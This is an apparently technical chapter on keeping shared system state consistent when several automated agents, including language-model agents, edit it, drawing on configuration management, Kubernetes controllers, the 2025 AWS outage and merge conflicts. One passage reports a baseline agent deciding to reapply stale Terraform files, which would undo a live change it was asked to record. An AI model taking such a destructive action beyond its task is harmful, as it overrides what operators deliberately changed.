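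When duplicates do little harm, a designer may prefer to allow them and clean up afterwards. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a shop that sells an item it has run out of, then sends the customer an apology and a coupon. If two agents fill in the same placeholder, the team can keep one version and lose only the work spent on the other, but if both agents pay the same invoice, they have to get the extra payment back.

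## Convergent configuration management

Letting agents act first and cleaning up afterwards works only if someone has specified the clean state. System administrators have long faced this problem with large groups of machines. Each machine has thousands of files and settings, which keep changing as people make urgent fixes by hand, updates replace files and disks fill up. A script that lists the changes to make is written for a particular starting state, and many of the machines will no longer be in that state when it runs.

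In *Computer Immunology*, Burgess (1998) proposed that computers should repair themselves, as a body does, instead of waiting for an administrator. CFEngine, a maintenance program Burgess had been developing since 1993, already did some of this. Its user describes the state a machine should be in. CFEngine compares the machine with the description, repairs any differences, and does nothing once they match. Burgess also had in mind sites where several administrators work independently and rarely talk to each other, a situation close to that of agents sharing a system. CFEngine protected such sites against repeated tasks and hanging processes, but these protections don't help if the administrators want different things.

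### Idempotent and convergent operations

An operation can be written as a function f that takes a system from state x to state f(x). It is idempotent if

f(f(x)) = f(x) for every state x,

so applying it a second time changes nothing. A fixed point is a state that the operation leaves alone, so f(x) = x. An operation is convergent if repeating it brings the system from any starting state to a target, and the target is a fixed point. CRDTs converge in a different sense, since their copies come to match one another but not any chosen target.

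Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, expresses CFEngine's behaviour in two equations. One takes any state to the promised state, and the other takes the promised state to itself. An operation that satisfies both reaches its target in one step and is therefore idempotent too. But an operation can have either property without the other. Suppose an application should have exactly five replicas:

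| Operation | Starting from 2 | Starting from 8 | Idempotent? | Convergent to 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the number to 5 | 5, 5, 5 … | 5, 5, 5 … | yes | yes |
| Raise it to 5 if it is lower | 5, 5, 5 … | 8, 8, 8 … | yes | no |
| Move it one step closer to 5 | 3, 4, 5, 5 … | 7, 6, 5, 5 … | no | yes |
| Add 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6 … | 9, 10, 11 … | no | no |

Whether an operation is convergent also depends on the target, which can be a set of acceptable states. If the target were "at least five replicas", the second operation would be convergent.

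Idempotence lets an agent safely repeat a tool call when the reply is lost. Convergence also repairs damage that nobody foresaw. In the canary case, an operation that puts every deployment on the good image would have corrected the canary the next time it ran, as long as its description included canaries.

Scripts that are supposed to converge sometimes don't, for instance if the network fails during a package download. *Asserting Reliable Convergence for Configuration Management Scripts* (2016) therefore tests scripts by mapping the states they can pass through and checking whether they still reach the target.

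*On system rollback and totalised fields* (Burgess and Couch, 2021) shows algebraically what is lost when a change guarantees the end state. It distinguishes relative changes, such as "add 3", from absolute changes, such as "set to 5". Relative changes commute and can be undone by subtracting the same amount, but they aren't idempotent. Absolute changes are idempotent, but they don't commute, because the last one determines the value. They also have no inverse, since a value of 5 doesn't show whether it was previously 2 or 8. An agent can undo such a change only if it saved the old value, as CoAgent's tools do. Even restoring the old value may not restore the machine. If someone removes a firewall and a virus gets in, putting the firewall back doesn't remove the virus.

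### The dispute over order

Traugott and Brown (2002), in *Why Order Matters*, argued that a fixed order of changes was essential, though users of convergent tools often regarded it as a restriction to avoid. They distinguished three ways of managing machines: divergent, in which machines drift away from their intended condition; convergent, in which they move towards a description that covers only part of the disk; and congruent, in which they match a complete description. To achieve congruence, a tool keeps a journal of every change since the first installation and replays it in the same order on each machine. Traugott and Brown predicted that making the same changes in the same order would always be the cheapest way to keep two machines behaving identically.

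They had several reasons. A convergent tool might manage only a few hundred files, and a later change may depend on an unmanaged file that differs between machines. They also cited work by Jeffrey D'Amelia and John Hart, who showed that the order of installing Red Hat Linux packages can affect the result even when the packages declare no dependencies on one another. Finally, a maintenance tool can change the software it runs on. To upgrade itself from version 1 to version 2, for example, CFEngine has to install the new program before using instructions written for it, because the old version can't run them.

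Traugott and Brown's evidence on cost is weaker. They estimated that most organisations would recover the cost of switching from divergent to congruent management within eight months, but they based this on their own experience and calculations. Traugott had also created ISconf, the only tool they knew of that was designed for congruent management.

The main argument against relying on a journal, made by Burgess and Couch, is that users and overlapping programs change a machine in ways no journal records. Traugott and Brown would rebuild a machine that had strayed from its description. They accepted that convergent tools are better at repairing themselves, and that a fixed order isn't needed if all machines start from a known condition and the changes don't interact. So the dispute is largely about how often changes are really independent. The Red Hat example supports Traugott and Brown,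 since even the people who built the packages had missed some interactions.

Traugott and Brown list two independent automatic agents working on one machine among the causes of divergence. A journal would prevent this divergence only if the agents coordinated by submitting every change to it and waiting their turn. Convergent operations can prevent it without coordination, but only if they are compatible.

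### Promises about a shared setting

Burgess proposed promise theory in 2004 to describe systems whose parts make their own decisions. In this theory, an "agent" is anything that can make a promise, including a person, a program or a file. A promise declares an intention, and *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) stresses that it is neither a guarantee nor an obligation. The basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour.

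Suppose that maintenance programs A and B both manage the port on which a web server accepts connections. In promise theory, A can't promise that the port will be 80, because that also depends on B. It can only promise to set the port to 80 whenever it finds another value. If B makes the same promise about 443, both can keep their promises while the port keeps switching between the two values. *A process algebra based framework for promise theory* (2007) makes each agent responsible for not promising incompatible tasks, but that doesn't prevent this conflict, because each program's own promises are compatible.

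The web server could promise a value for its own port, since it can accept one program's request and refuse the other's. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle, meaning that the receiver has the final say. But many shared settings have no receiver that can refuse a request. For example, any program with write permission can change an ordinary configuration file.

*Modeling Next Generation Configuration Management Tools* (Burgess and Couch, 2006) offers two solutions. One agent can make a "coordination promise" to follow another's choice on a particular matter. Or a site can have one manager for each "aspect", a group of settings whose values have to fit together. For example, a machine's name may appear in many files, and a single manager should control all of them. Burgess and Couch also warn that an administrator can no longer predict a system if a second administrator is secretly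 changing it.

### Two cases that never settle

In the port example, operation A's only fixed point is 80 and operation B's is 443. Each is idempotent and, on its own, convergent. But whatever value the port has, at least one of them will change it, so the port keeps changing for as long as both continue to run. Locks don't help, because they only make the programs take turns, and every value the port then takes is one that a serial run could have produced. The state therefore passes the serial-order test but fails the settling test, and the only solution is to change what one of the programs is meant to do.

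In the second case, a state that satisfies both programs does exist. When a service is enabled, program A turns encryption on and program B turns it off. Neither program does anything when the service is disabled, so that state satisfies both.

| State | What A does | What B does |
|---|---|---|
| Service enabled, encryption on | nothing | turns encryption off |
| Service enabled, encryption off | turns encryption on | nothing |
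| Service disabled, encryption on or off | nothing | nothing |

Both operations are idempotent, and they share two fixed points, the two states in which the service is disabled. But neither program can disable the service, so if it starts out enabled, the programs switch encryption on and off forever. A designer who checks only that some state satisfies both policies would approve them. The check also has to establish that the programs can reach such a state.

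Always running A before B makes the result predictable, since every round ends with encryption off. But encryption still turns on and off in each round, so A's policy never holds for long.

### When separate operations converge together

Two idempotent operations f and g always settle if they commute, meaning that f(g(x)) = g(f(x)) for every state x. Let y be the state after each has run once, so y = f(g(x)). Then

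f(y) = f(f(g(x))) = f(g(x)) = y, and

g(y) = g(f(g(x))) = g(g(f(x))) = g(f(x)) = y.

Neither operation changes y, and the programs reach it whichever runs first and however often each repeats. A similar argument works for commuting operations that need several steps to converge, as long as each runs often enough. In both cases above, the operations don't commute.

Operations commute if each reads and writes only its own settings. Separating only the writes is not enough. When the two agents keep halving x and y in response to each other, each agent's operation is idempotent and changes only its own number, and both agents accept x = y = 0, but they never reach it.

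Two programs can also share a setting safely if the ranges they accept overlap. Suppose one raises the number of replicas to at least 3 to keep a service reliable, and another lowers it to at most 10 to limit costs. These operations commute, and the number settles between 3 and 10. If each program set an exact number instead, the setting would settle only if both numbers were the same. It therefore helps to give agents ranges instead of exact values wherever the task allows it.

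The proof assumes that each operation runs without interruption. But convergent operations can recover from a stale read, because they work from any starting state and the next undisturbed run corrects the mistake.

Settling doesn't guarantee that the results fit together. If one program sets a server's port to 443 and another sets its client's port to 80, both finish because the settings are separate, but the client can't connect. Burgess and Couch therefore assign managers to groups of linked settings rather than to individual ones.

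### When the maintainer is a language model

The argument so far treats an operation as a function, which always produces the same result from the same state, but a language-model agent may produce different results. Burgess describes a prompt as a vague limit on what the agent might do, and notes that a longer prompt doesn't make the response fully predictable. An agent told only to make a web server reachable might choose port 80 in one run and port 443 in the next. It can then act as both A and B in the port example, even though each run is reasonable.

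Variation matters less when an agent is repairing a faulty state than when it should leave a correct one alone. Suppose that each run repairs a faulty state with probability p and spoils a correct one with probability r, independently of earlier runs. In the long run, repairs and new faults must balance. If s is the share of runs after which the state is correct, then

(1 − s)p = sr, which gives s = p/(p + r).

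With p = 0.8 and r = 0.05, the state is correct about 94 per cent of the time. Raising p to 0.95 improves this only to 95 per cent. But if an ordinary, predictable program checks the state first and calls the agent only when something is wrong, r falls to zero. The state then eventually becomes correct and stays correct unless something else disturbs it, even if the agent succeeds in only half of its attempts.

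The check covers only what the description lists, so an agent that repairs one setting may damage another that nobody listed. A failed attempt may also do harm that later attempts can't reverse, such as deleting data.

Traugott and Brown's journal is another way to remove the variation. A tool can record the commands that an agent ran on a test machine and replay them elsewhere without calling the model again. This makes the changes repeatable, but the agent chose its commands for the test machine, so they may not suit a machine in a different state.

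### Agents that edit infrastructure code

An agent can also write a description of the desired state and leave ordinary software to apply it. Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud systems, works from configuration files that declare which servers, networks and other resources should exist. It compares the files with what exists in the cloud and makes the changes needed to match them. The agent's choices can still vary from run to run, but once it has edited the files, Terraform applies the same description every time.

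The difficulty comes when someone changes the cloud directly. Engineers do this to fix an urgent fault, try out a setting or switch on extra logging. The files are then out of date, and Terraform will undo the change the next time it applies them. This mismatch is called infrastructure drift. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, built a system called NSync, which updates the files to include the outside changes:

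1. NSync collects the cloud provider's log of requests, which records changes however someone made them.
2. A language model labels each request as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something.
3. Software removes changes that cancel out, such as a server that someone created and later deleted.
4. An agent edits the Terraform files and uses read-only tools to check whether any differences remain. It can't test an edit by applying it, because that could disrupt the live system.
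5. The agent saves lessons from successful edits for later use on the same project.

Yang, Guan and colleagues tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five projects of 47 to 1,930 resources. They compared it with a plain agent that had the same model and logs, and general tools for editing files and running commands.

| System | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in three attempts |
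|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 49% | 71% |
| NSync | 80% | 97% |

The plain agent's single-attempt success rate varied between 43 and 55 per cent over three runs. If all cases were equally hard and all attempts independent, three attempts would have succeeded in about 87 per cent of cases for the plain agent and 99 per cent for NSync. The actual figures were lower, which suggests that some cases are hard every time and that retrying helps less than this calculation implies. The researchers could recognise a correct attempt because they had created the drift themselves and knew the right answer. In ordinary use, someone would have to work out which of three different edits to trust.

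The plain agent sometimes made a more serious mistake than writing a file badly. It concluded that it should apply the existing files, which would have undone the outside change it was supposed to record. Terraform's preview encourages this mistake because it treats the files as correct and proposes changing the cloud to match. NSync instead gives its agent a short report of what differs and where the relevant code is. When the researchers removed this report in tests on one project, success within three attempts fell from 98 to 60 per cent.

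Terraform and NSync act on the same shared state. Terraform sets the actual number of replicas to the declared number, and NSync sets the declared number to the actual one. Both operations are idempotent, and neither changes anything once the numbers match, so the state settles as soon as either has run. But they don't commute. If the files declare 2 replicas and an agent has raised the actual number to 5 during a surge in traffic, running Terraform first gives 2 and running NSync first gives 5. Operations that don't commute can still converge, but the outcome may depend on which runs first.

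In this example, running NSync first preserves a useful repair. If the outside change had been a mistake, such as installing a faulty image, NSync would have written the mistake into the configuration, and Terraform would then have maintained it. Yang, Guan and colleagues assume that every outside change should be kept, and leave deciding which changes to reverse to future work. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, and a newer one would probably write better edits. But the request log records only what changed, so even a much stronger model would need other evidence of whether the people responsible for the system wanted the change.

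## Desired-state control loops

A desired-state control loop compares a description with the actual system repeatedly for as long as the system is running, whereas Terraform does so only when someone runs it. Kubernetes' *Controllers* gives the example of a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature, compares it with the chosen one and switches the heating on or off. Kubernetes relies on many such loops, called controllers, each of which manages one aspect of the cluster. An agent that works on a cluster therefore often just edits a declaration, and the controllers change the machines to match.

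### One pass through the loop

Suppose an operator has declared that an application should have three replicas, and one of them has just crashed.

1. The "spec" in the application's record holds the declared state, three replicas.
2. The controller reads the observed state, which the record holds as its "status". It shows two replicas.
3. The controller compares the numbers and finds one replica missing.
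4. It asks the API server, the program through which everything in the cluster reads and changes the shared records, to add a record for one more pod. (A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs, here a single replica.) Other controllers then choose a machine and start the pod.
5. The status now shows three replicas. The controller keeps comparing, but does nothing until the numbers differ again.

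The control loop maintains the state listed in the record, even if that state is wrong. In the canary anomaly, the canary's own record listed the bad image, so no controller had anything to correct.

### Acting on the current state

Controllers receive notifications when records change, but a well-designed controller uses them only as a prompt to read the current state. Engineers call this design level-triggered, as opposed to edge-triggered, where a program acts on each change.

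Suppose three replicas are running. An operator raises the declared number to five and then lowers it to four, but the message about the first change gets lost. An edge-triggered program receives only "one fewer" and ends up with two replicas. A level-triggered controller reads the declared number, four, counts three running replicas, and adds one. Missed messages don't change the result as long as the controller eventually reads the current record.

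*Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022) explains that controllers have to act on a cluster's current state because storing and sending its full history would take too many resources. The researchers also found controllers that relied on observing particular changes. One, which managed the Cassandra database, deleted a storage volume when it detected that the matching pod had been marked for deletion. When the researchers delayed notifications until the pod was gone, the controller never deleted the volume, although the current state included a volume without a pod. New database pods then failed when they tried to reuse that volume.

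An agent's context holds only past readings, so to be level-triggered, the agent must reread the current state just before it changes anything. It also needs absolute instructions, such as "set the number to five", rather than relative ones.

### Versions, owners and leases

Controllers, people and agents may all write to the same record. Kubernetes has three mechanisms for this, which prevent different accidents.

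| Mechanism | Prevents | Still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Version check | overwriting a record that has changed since the writer read it | overwriting it after a fresh read, or using outdated values from other records |
| Field ownership | accidentally changing a field that another writer manages | forced changes and ordinary updates |
| Lease | two copies of the same controller working at once | conflicts between different controllers |

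Version checks are a form of optimistic concurrency control for single records, in which the API server rejects any update based on an outdated version. Sun, Ma and colleagues point out in *Anvil* that a controller could fail this check forever. One of Kubernetes' built-in controllers keeps writing the status of running nodes into a record, and each write can invalidate another controller's update to the same record.

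Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* describes ownership of individual fields within a record. Each writer, called a field manager, sends only the fields it needs to set, and the API server records which managers own each field. If a manager tries to change a field that another manager owns, the request fails. The manager can then force the change, give up its claim, or accept the current value and share ownership.

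Suppose a user's Kubernetes file declares three replicas, and the user then turns on an autoscaler, a controller that adjusts the number to the load. Applying the file again with that line still in it could undo the autoscaler's work. But if the user deletes the line before the autoscaler has set its own number, Kubernetes falls back to its default of one replica. It is safe to delete the line only after the autoscaler has changed the number and Kubernetes has reported a conflict to the user.

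Strimzi (2026), whose controller runs the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, adopted field ownership after conflicts of this kind. Another tool, Kyverno, added a note to records that Strimzi managed. Strimzi removed the note when it rebuilt each record from its own description, Kyverno added it again, and the cycle could continue indefinitely. With field ownership, Strimzi leaves the note in place. But when another program changes a field that Strimzi sets, Strimzi logs the conflict and forces the value back. If the other program also forces its value, the field will still alternate between the two.

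Kubernetes strongly recommends that controllers always force changes to records they own, because a controller may have no way to resolve a conflict. An AI agent can often resolve one by looking up who manages the field, finding out why, and asking. Agents should therefore probably not force changes by default, and their software should withhold the force option unless someone approves it. Ordinary updates also need restricting, because they never fail over an ownership conflict.

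Agents also need separate names. The standard command-line tool, kubectl, uses the name "kubectl" unless the user chooses another, so Kubernetes treats two agents that keep the default as one manager and doesn't warn them when they change each other's fields. They can also delete each other's settings by accident. When a manager leaves out a field that it applied last time, Kubernetes removes the field or resets it to its default, unless another manager also owns it. If agent A applies a record with a memory limit and agent B, under the same name, applies a version without one, Kubernetes removes the limit.

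Operators often run several copies of a controller so that one can take over if another fails. According to Kubernetes' *Leases*, only the copy that holds the lease is active, while the others stand by. Materialize's *LeaderElection* describes the usual procedure, in which the active copy keeps renewing the lease and another takes over if it sees no renewal for a set time.

A lease would suit a job that only one agent should do, such as repairing a cluster. The software around the agent would have to renew the lease, because a model may reason for longer than the lease lasts. That software would also have to detect when the agent is stuck and stop renewing the lease, or it would never expire. A slow agent could also keep working after its lease expires, as can happen with claims in CodeCRDT.

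### What Anvil proves

Sun, Ma and colleagues asked what a correct controller should guarantee, and built Anvil, a tool for proving that a controller's code does so. Their guarantee, called eventually stable reconciliation, is a formula about every possible run of the system. For every description d of a desired state,

□(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d)).

Here desire(d) means that d is the current declaration, and match(d) means that the cluster matches d. The symbol □ means "always, from now on", and ◇ means "now or at some later time". The formula means that if the declaration stops changing, the cluster eventually matches it and stays matched. The outermost □ means that this guarantee holds from every moment of the run, whatever happened before.

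The proof needs several assumptions besides a declaration that stops changing:

1. Crashes and failed requests can happen any number of times, but eventually stop.
2. Other controllers eventually stop interfering.
3. Every part of the system that could act eventually gets a turn.
4. The descriptions of Kubernetes and other outside software that the proof relies on are accurate.

The researchers first prove that the surroundings eventually become calm, and then that the controller reaches the desired state from any starting point in calm surroundings. A request based on an old declaration may still be on its way when the new declaration arrives, so they also have to prove that such requests eventually disappear.

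The three controllers built and verified with Anvil each took about two and a half person-months. Later tests with random crashes found no bugs, but other tests found one in the controller for ZooKeeper, a coordination service. The proof was valid but missed the bug because its fourth assumption was false. The description of ZooKeeper had left out what happens when its configuration is wrong.

Anvil can't rule out conflicts with custom controllers that nobody has modelled. An AI agent with permission to edit the cluster poses the same problem, and it would be harder to model because its behaviour isn't fixed. Anvil's guarantee also sets no time limit for reaching the desired state and doesn't rule out harm before then. RabbitMQ, a messaging system that can lose data when it shrinks, needed a separate proof that its controller never reduces the number of replicas.

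### Declarations that keep changing

If agents never stop editing a declaration, the formula's condition is never met, so the formula holds trivially. The controller then counts as correct even if the cluster never matches any declaration.

The declaration has to stay unchanged until the controller has finished applying it. Suppose a rollout takes ten minutes, every edit restarts it, and n agents each edit the declaration about once an hour at random times. The chance that ten minutes pass without another edit is e^(−n/6), which is about 72 per cent with two agents, 37 per cent with six and 4 per cent with twenty. Twenty agents make about 20 edits an hour, so the cluster would reach its declared state only about once every hour and a half, and the next edit would follow about three minutes later on average.

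Real edits are unlikely to be independent of each other. An agent that checks after two minutes and finds the old version still running may conclude that its edit failed and make another, which delays the rollout further. The remedy is to collect edits and apply them together, or to make agents wait until the cluster has finished applying the previous edit.

According to the Kubernetes documentation, a cluster may never become stable, and this doesn't matter as long as its controllers are running and can make useful changes. That is reasonable when the instability comes from machines failing and controllers replacing them, but less reassuring when agents base their next decisions on a half-finished rollout.

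### Two desired states for one record

Two controllers that want different values for one field, like the programs that disagreed about a port, can't both satisfy the guarantee. A single controller can also create this problem. While verifying their RabbitMQ controller, Sun, Ma and colleagues found that it could give the same name to the network services of two RabbitMQ clusters. Both clusters' declarations then applied to one record, which the controller kept changing back and forth. They noticed only because they couldn't complete the proof. They had copied the naming rule from the official RabbitMQ controller, which had the same bug.

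Each declaration was sensible by itself, and nobody had decided that the two clusters should share anything. Agents that create records could collide in the same way by choosing the same obvious name.

### Faults in widely used controllers

Most controllers have not been proven correct. Sun, Luo and colleagues tested ten popular controllers with a tool called Sieve. It runs an ordinary task, such as resizing a database, and records how the cluster changes. Then it repeats the task while disturbing the controller at a chosen moment, and checks for differences.

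Sieve found 46 new bugs, and the controllers' developers had confirmed 35 of them by publication. Eleven appeared when the controller crashed between two updates, 19 when it read outdated state, and 7 when it missed a change. The other 9 turned up by chance during the tests. Twelve of the bugs could shut down an application and 8 could lose data.

One of the worst bugs was in a controller for MongoDB, another database. The controller deletes a database's pods and storage once someone has marked the database for deletion. In the test, Sieve deleted a database, created a new one with the same name, and then connected the controller to an API server whose data was out of date. The controller read the old deletion mark and destroyed the new database. Checking the database's unique ID instead of its name would have prevented this. The same precaution makes sense for agents, whose contexts may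 contain instructions about an object that someone has since replaced.

Sieve creates its disturbances deliberately, so these results don't show how often the bugs occur in normal use. Some would be extremely rare. One requires a crash in the gap of about 0.7 milliseconds between two updates, during a task that takes about 440 seconds, so a crash at a random moment would fall in that gap about once in 630,000 times. But if an agent made the same two updates and reasoned for 30 seconds between them, a random crash would fall in the gap about once in 16 times. Faults that are negligible in ordinary controllers can therefore become common when an agent pauses to reason between the same steps.

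Known faults can also persist. *Garen* (2026), a paper from the company FriendliAI, examined 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers. It reports that many remain unresolved, and that developers often reject proposed fixes because the changes would slow the controller or break compatibility.

### Controllers that undo each other's work

Sieve tests one controller at a time. *Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2024) examines several controllers, each with its own goal, acting on the same pods. It collects 16 failures that came from interactions between a controller's own rules, between controllers, or between controllers and outside events.

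In one of them, a cluster had five machines in two groups and ten pods to place. The scheduler, which assigns pods to machines, had three preferences: to spread pods evenly over the machines, to spread them evenly over the two groups, and to favour one group. The first two were already incompatible. Ten pods are evenly spread over five machines only if each machine has two, so each group has an even number of pods, and the groups can't have five each. The scheduler treated these as preferences and placed the pods anyway. But the descheduler, which evicts badly placed pods, treated even spreading as a requirement:

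1. The descheduler evicts a pod because the spread is uneven.
2. Another controller notices that a pod is missing and creates a replacement.
3. The scheduler places the replacement where the old pod was.
4. The descheduler evicts it again.

All three followed their configuration, and the cycle never ended. Liu, Lim and colleagues traced the cycle to a flaw in the descheduler, which checked each spreading rule separately. If it had checked the rules together, it could have recognised that no placement would satisfy both and left the pods alone.

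Their tool, Kivi, searches a simplified model of the cluster for such failures by trying every order in which the controllers might act. In the eight cases they modelled, the failure appeared with at most three machines and six pods. This suggests that engineers can find many harmful combinations on a very small test cluster. But the evidence is limited because the researchers used the same eight cases both to choose the size at which Kivi stops searching and to evaluate the tool. Kivi also needs an exact model of each controller's logic, which nobody can write for an agent that decides as it goes.

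### An oscillation and its cure

Two simple loops can produce an endless cycle. Suppose each server can handle a load of 100 and the total load stays at 130. One loop protects performance by doubling the number of servers when they are more than 60 per cent busy. The other saves money by halving the number when they are less than 40 per cent busy.

| Servers | How busy they are | What happens |
|---|---|---|
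| 2 | 130/200 = 65% | the performance loop doubles the number |
| 4 | 130/400 = 32.5% | the cost loop halves the number |
| 2 | 65% | the performance loop doubles the number |

The number alternates between two and four as long as the load stays the same. Version checks and leases don't help, for the same reason that locks didn't in the port example. Field ownership stops the cycle only if one loop loses the right to change the number.

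The thresholds are the cause. Let U be the upper threshold, L the lower one and k the factor by which the loops change the number of servers. If utilisation u is above U, the performance loop multiplies the servers by k, and utilisation falls to u/k. The cost loop leaves this alone if u/k is at least L. Since u is greater than U, that is always so if

U/k ≥ L, or equivalently U/L ≥ k.

The same condition works in the other direction. If u is below L, the cost loop raises utilisation to ku, which is less than kL and therefore no more than U. So U/L must be at least the scaling factor k. If the ratio is smaller, any utilisation between U and kL starts a cycle.

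In the example, U/L is 60/40 = 1.5, but k is 2. With two servers, every load between 120 and 160 causes the cycle, while loads from 80 to 120 cause no change, so an engineer who tested the loops only with a load of 100 would see nothing wrong.

Lowering L to 30 per cent makes the ratio 2, and the system stays at four servers, which are 32.5 per cent busy, but this leaves more capacity idle. Adding or removing one server at a time avoids the extra idle capacity. Going from two servers to three changes capacity by a factor of 1.5, and the three servers are 43 per cent busy, so neither loop makes a further change. A single program could also calculate the number of servers directly from the load. With a target of 50 per cent, it would calculate 130/50 = 2.6 and round up to three, however many servers were running before.

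The derivation assumes that the load is constant and that new servers start helping immediately. In another of Kivi's cases, which involved more than 150 pods, pods used a lot of processing power while starting up. The autoscaler responded by creating more pods, which did the same, until it reached the maximum allowed. No choice of thresholds fixes this if the new pods themselves create the load, so the autoscaler has to ignore the start-up period.

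AI agents with goals like these could behave the same way. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), an opinion piece by Cisco vice president Joe Vaccaro, imagines a performance agent that doubles a database's capacity, a cost agent that sees waste and starts merging databases, and a routing agent that sends traffic through them. In this scenario, the database is down two minutes later. Vaccaro argues that an agent can't reliably tell whether another agent's change was a mistake or a decision, so it may reverse a deliberate change.

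The condition U/L ≥ k is harder to check for such agents because they may have no fixed thresholds. An agent told to "avoid waste" might accept 35 per cent utilisation on one occasion and not on another. Unlike the two simple loops, though, an agent that reads the recent history could notice that the number has changed six times in an hour and stop. Designers shouldn't rely on this, but an operator can set hard limits in ordinary software, such as a minimum time between changes in opposite directions, which slows any cycle whatever the agents decide.

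### The AWS outage of October 2025

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows how ordinary programs can together cause a failure that none of them would cause alone. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the outage, which affected DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Two kinds of program keep AWS's DNS records up to date. A Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the addresses that each name should lead to, and three Enactors, working independently in different locations, apply the plans.

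An Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied, but only once, before it starts. It then works through the names one by one. After finishing, it deletes plans that are much older than its own. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow:

| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | DynamoDB's regional DNS record |
|---|---|---|
| checks that its plan is newer (true at this moment) | | an earlier plan |
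| keeps retrying on other names | applies a much newer plan to every name | the newest plan |
| applies its plan, which is now very old | begins deleting old plans | the old plan |
| | deletes the plan that the slow Enactor has just applied | empty |

With the record empty, programs couldn't open new connections to DynamoDB in the region through its public address. The automation couldn't repair the record because the missing plan left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply a new one, so engineers restored the record by hand. DynamoDB was unavailable to many customers for almost three hours, and other services were affected until the following afternoon.

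If the Enactors had taken turns, the record would have held the newest plan in either order, because the fast one would have replaced the slow one's plan if it went second, and the slow one's check would have failed otherwise. The outage therefore fails the serial-order test, like the canary anomaly. The DNS changes were transactions, but the check was outside them, so it could be out of date by the time the Enactor wrote. Repeating the check as part of each write would have stopped the old plan. Alternatively, the clean-up could have checked, in the same step as the deletion, that no record was using the plan.

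Vaccaro uses the outage as an example of systems that each worked correctly, while AWS calls the cause a latent defect, a race condition. Both descriptions are defensible, because each Enactor would have been correct on its own, but the procedure they shared was unsafe when one fell far behind.

The outage happened without AI agents, so stale checks and unsafe deletions are not specific to them, though agents would make some of the conditions more common. It depended on an unusual delay between a check and a write, whereas agents routinely spend minutes between the two. The remedy may also have to be different. If AWS corrects the Enactor's code, every Enactor will follow the new procedure. An agent told to check again before it writes may not do it, so the check belongs in the tool that performs the write. An agent might have recognised that an empty record for a major service must be wrong,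 but it might also have improvised a repair that caused further damage.

The recovery produced a documented oscillation, again without AI agents. AWS was starting new servers faster than it could set up their network connections, so healthy servers sometimes failed automatic health checks. The system removed servers from use after a failed check and returned them after the next successful one. This alternation overloaded the checking system, which caused more removals until engineers switched off the automatic response. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail. The limit works even if nobody knows why the checks are failing, and it would work equally well if an AI agent were removing the servers.

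## Edits that merge cleanly but disagree in meaning

The declarations that control loops enforce are usually text files stored alongside a project's code. Agents that edit them in parallel often work in separate copies of the project. Git, the most widely used version-control program, later merges the copies. It reports a conflict when two agents have changed the same lines differently, but it doesn't check whether changes in different places make sense together.

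### How a three-way merge works

If a line appears in agent A's copy of a file but not in agent B's, either A added it or B deleted it, and the two copies alone don't show which. A three-way merge therefore also uses the base, the version from which both copies started. It divides the file into regions and compares the three versions of each region. Let O be a region's text in the base, and let A and B be its text in the two agents' copies:

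- If A = O, only agent B can have changed the region, so the merge uses B.
- If B = O, the merge uses A.
- If A = B, the agents made the same change, and the merge uses it once.
- Otherwise, Git reports a conflict, which someone has to resolve.

This prevents many lost updates, because the merged file keeps both agents' changes if they are in different places. (A text CRDT also merges overlapping edits, character by character.)

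Because the rule compares only text, it reports a conflict when two agents indent the same lines differently, even though the program may behave the same in both copies. It also misses incompatible changes that agents make in different files, which produce a semantic conflict.

### A renamed function and a bypassed cache

Suppose a shop's program defines a function called `total` in one file and calls it in another. Agent A has to rename `total` to `total_with_tax`. It searches the whole project for calls to the old name, finds one and updates it. Meanwhile, agent B writes a new file that prints invoices and also calls `total`. Each agent runs the tests in its own copy of the project, and they pass.

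| File | Base | Agent A's copy | Agent B's copy | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pricing | defines `total` | defines `total_with_tax` | unchanged | defines `total_with_tax` |
| checkout | calls `total` | calls `total_with_tax` | unchanged | calls `total_with_tax` |
| invoices | doesn't exist | doesn't exist | calls `total` | calls `total` |

The agents changed different files, so Git reports no conflict. But the merged program has no function called `total`, so it fails when printing an invoice. A searched thoroughly, but B's call wasn't in A's copy. If the agents had taken turns, either order would have worked, because B would have seen the new name or A would have found B's call. The merged state therefore fails both the serial-order test and the fit test.

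Only overlapping writes conflict, as under snapshot isolation. The broken call corresponds to write skew because A relied on a set of calls that B was adding to, and B relied on a name that A was changing.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example that is harder to notice. Agent A speeds up a price service by caching recently read prices, and changes the existing update function to clear the cached price. Agent B adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. After the merge, a customer looks up a price of 100, B's function lowers it to 80, and the next lookup still returns 100. A's change requires every price update to clear the cache, and B couldn't have known that.

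### Type checks, tests and merge queues

The following table shows whether common remedies would detect these two problems.

| Remedy | Call to the old name | Update that bypasses the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Type check on the merged code | yes | no |
| Tests on the merged code | if a test runs the new call | if a test reads a price, bulk-updates it and reads it again |
| Merge queue | if its tests do | if its tests do |
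| Separate files for each agent | no | no |
| Declared intentions | if A declares the rename and B declares the call | if A declares the new rule and B declares that it will write prices |
| Language model reviewing the merge | probably | possibly |

A type checker examines a program without running it. It can find calls to missing functions, missing arguments and values of the wrong type, but it doesn't check what the values mean. Suppose one agent changes an `amount` field from dollars to cents, while another writes code that reads the field as dollars. The field is a number either way, so the type check passes, and the second agent's totals are a hundred times too high. If the first agent also renames the field `amount_cents`, the type checker can detect the outdated code. Agents should therefore change a name whenever they change its meaning.

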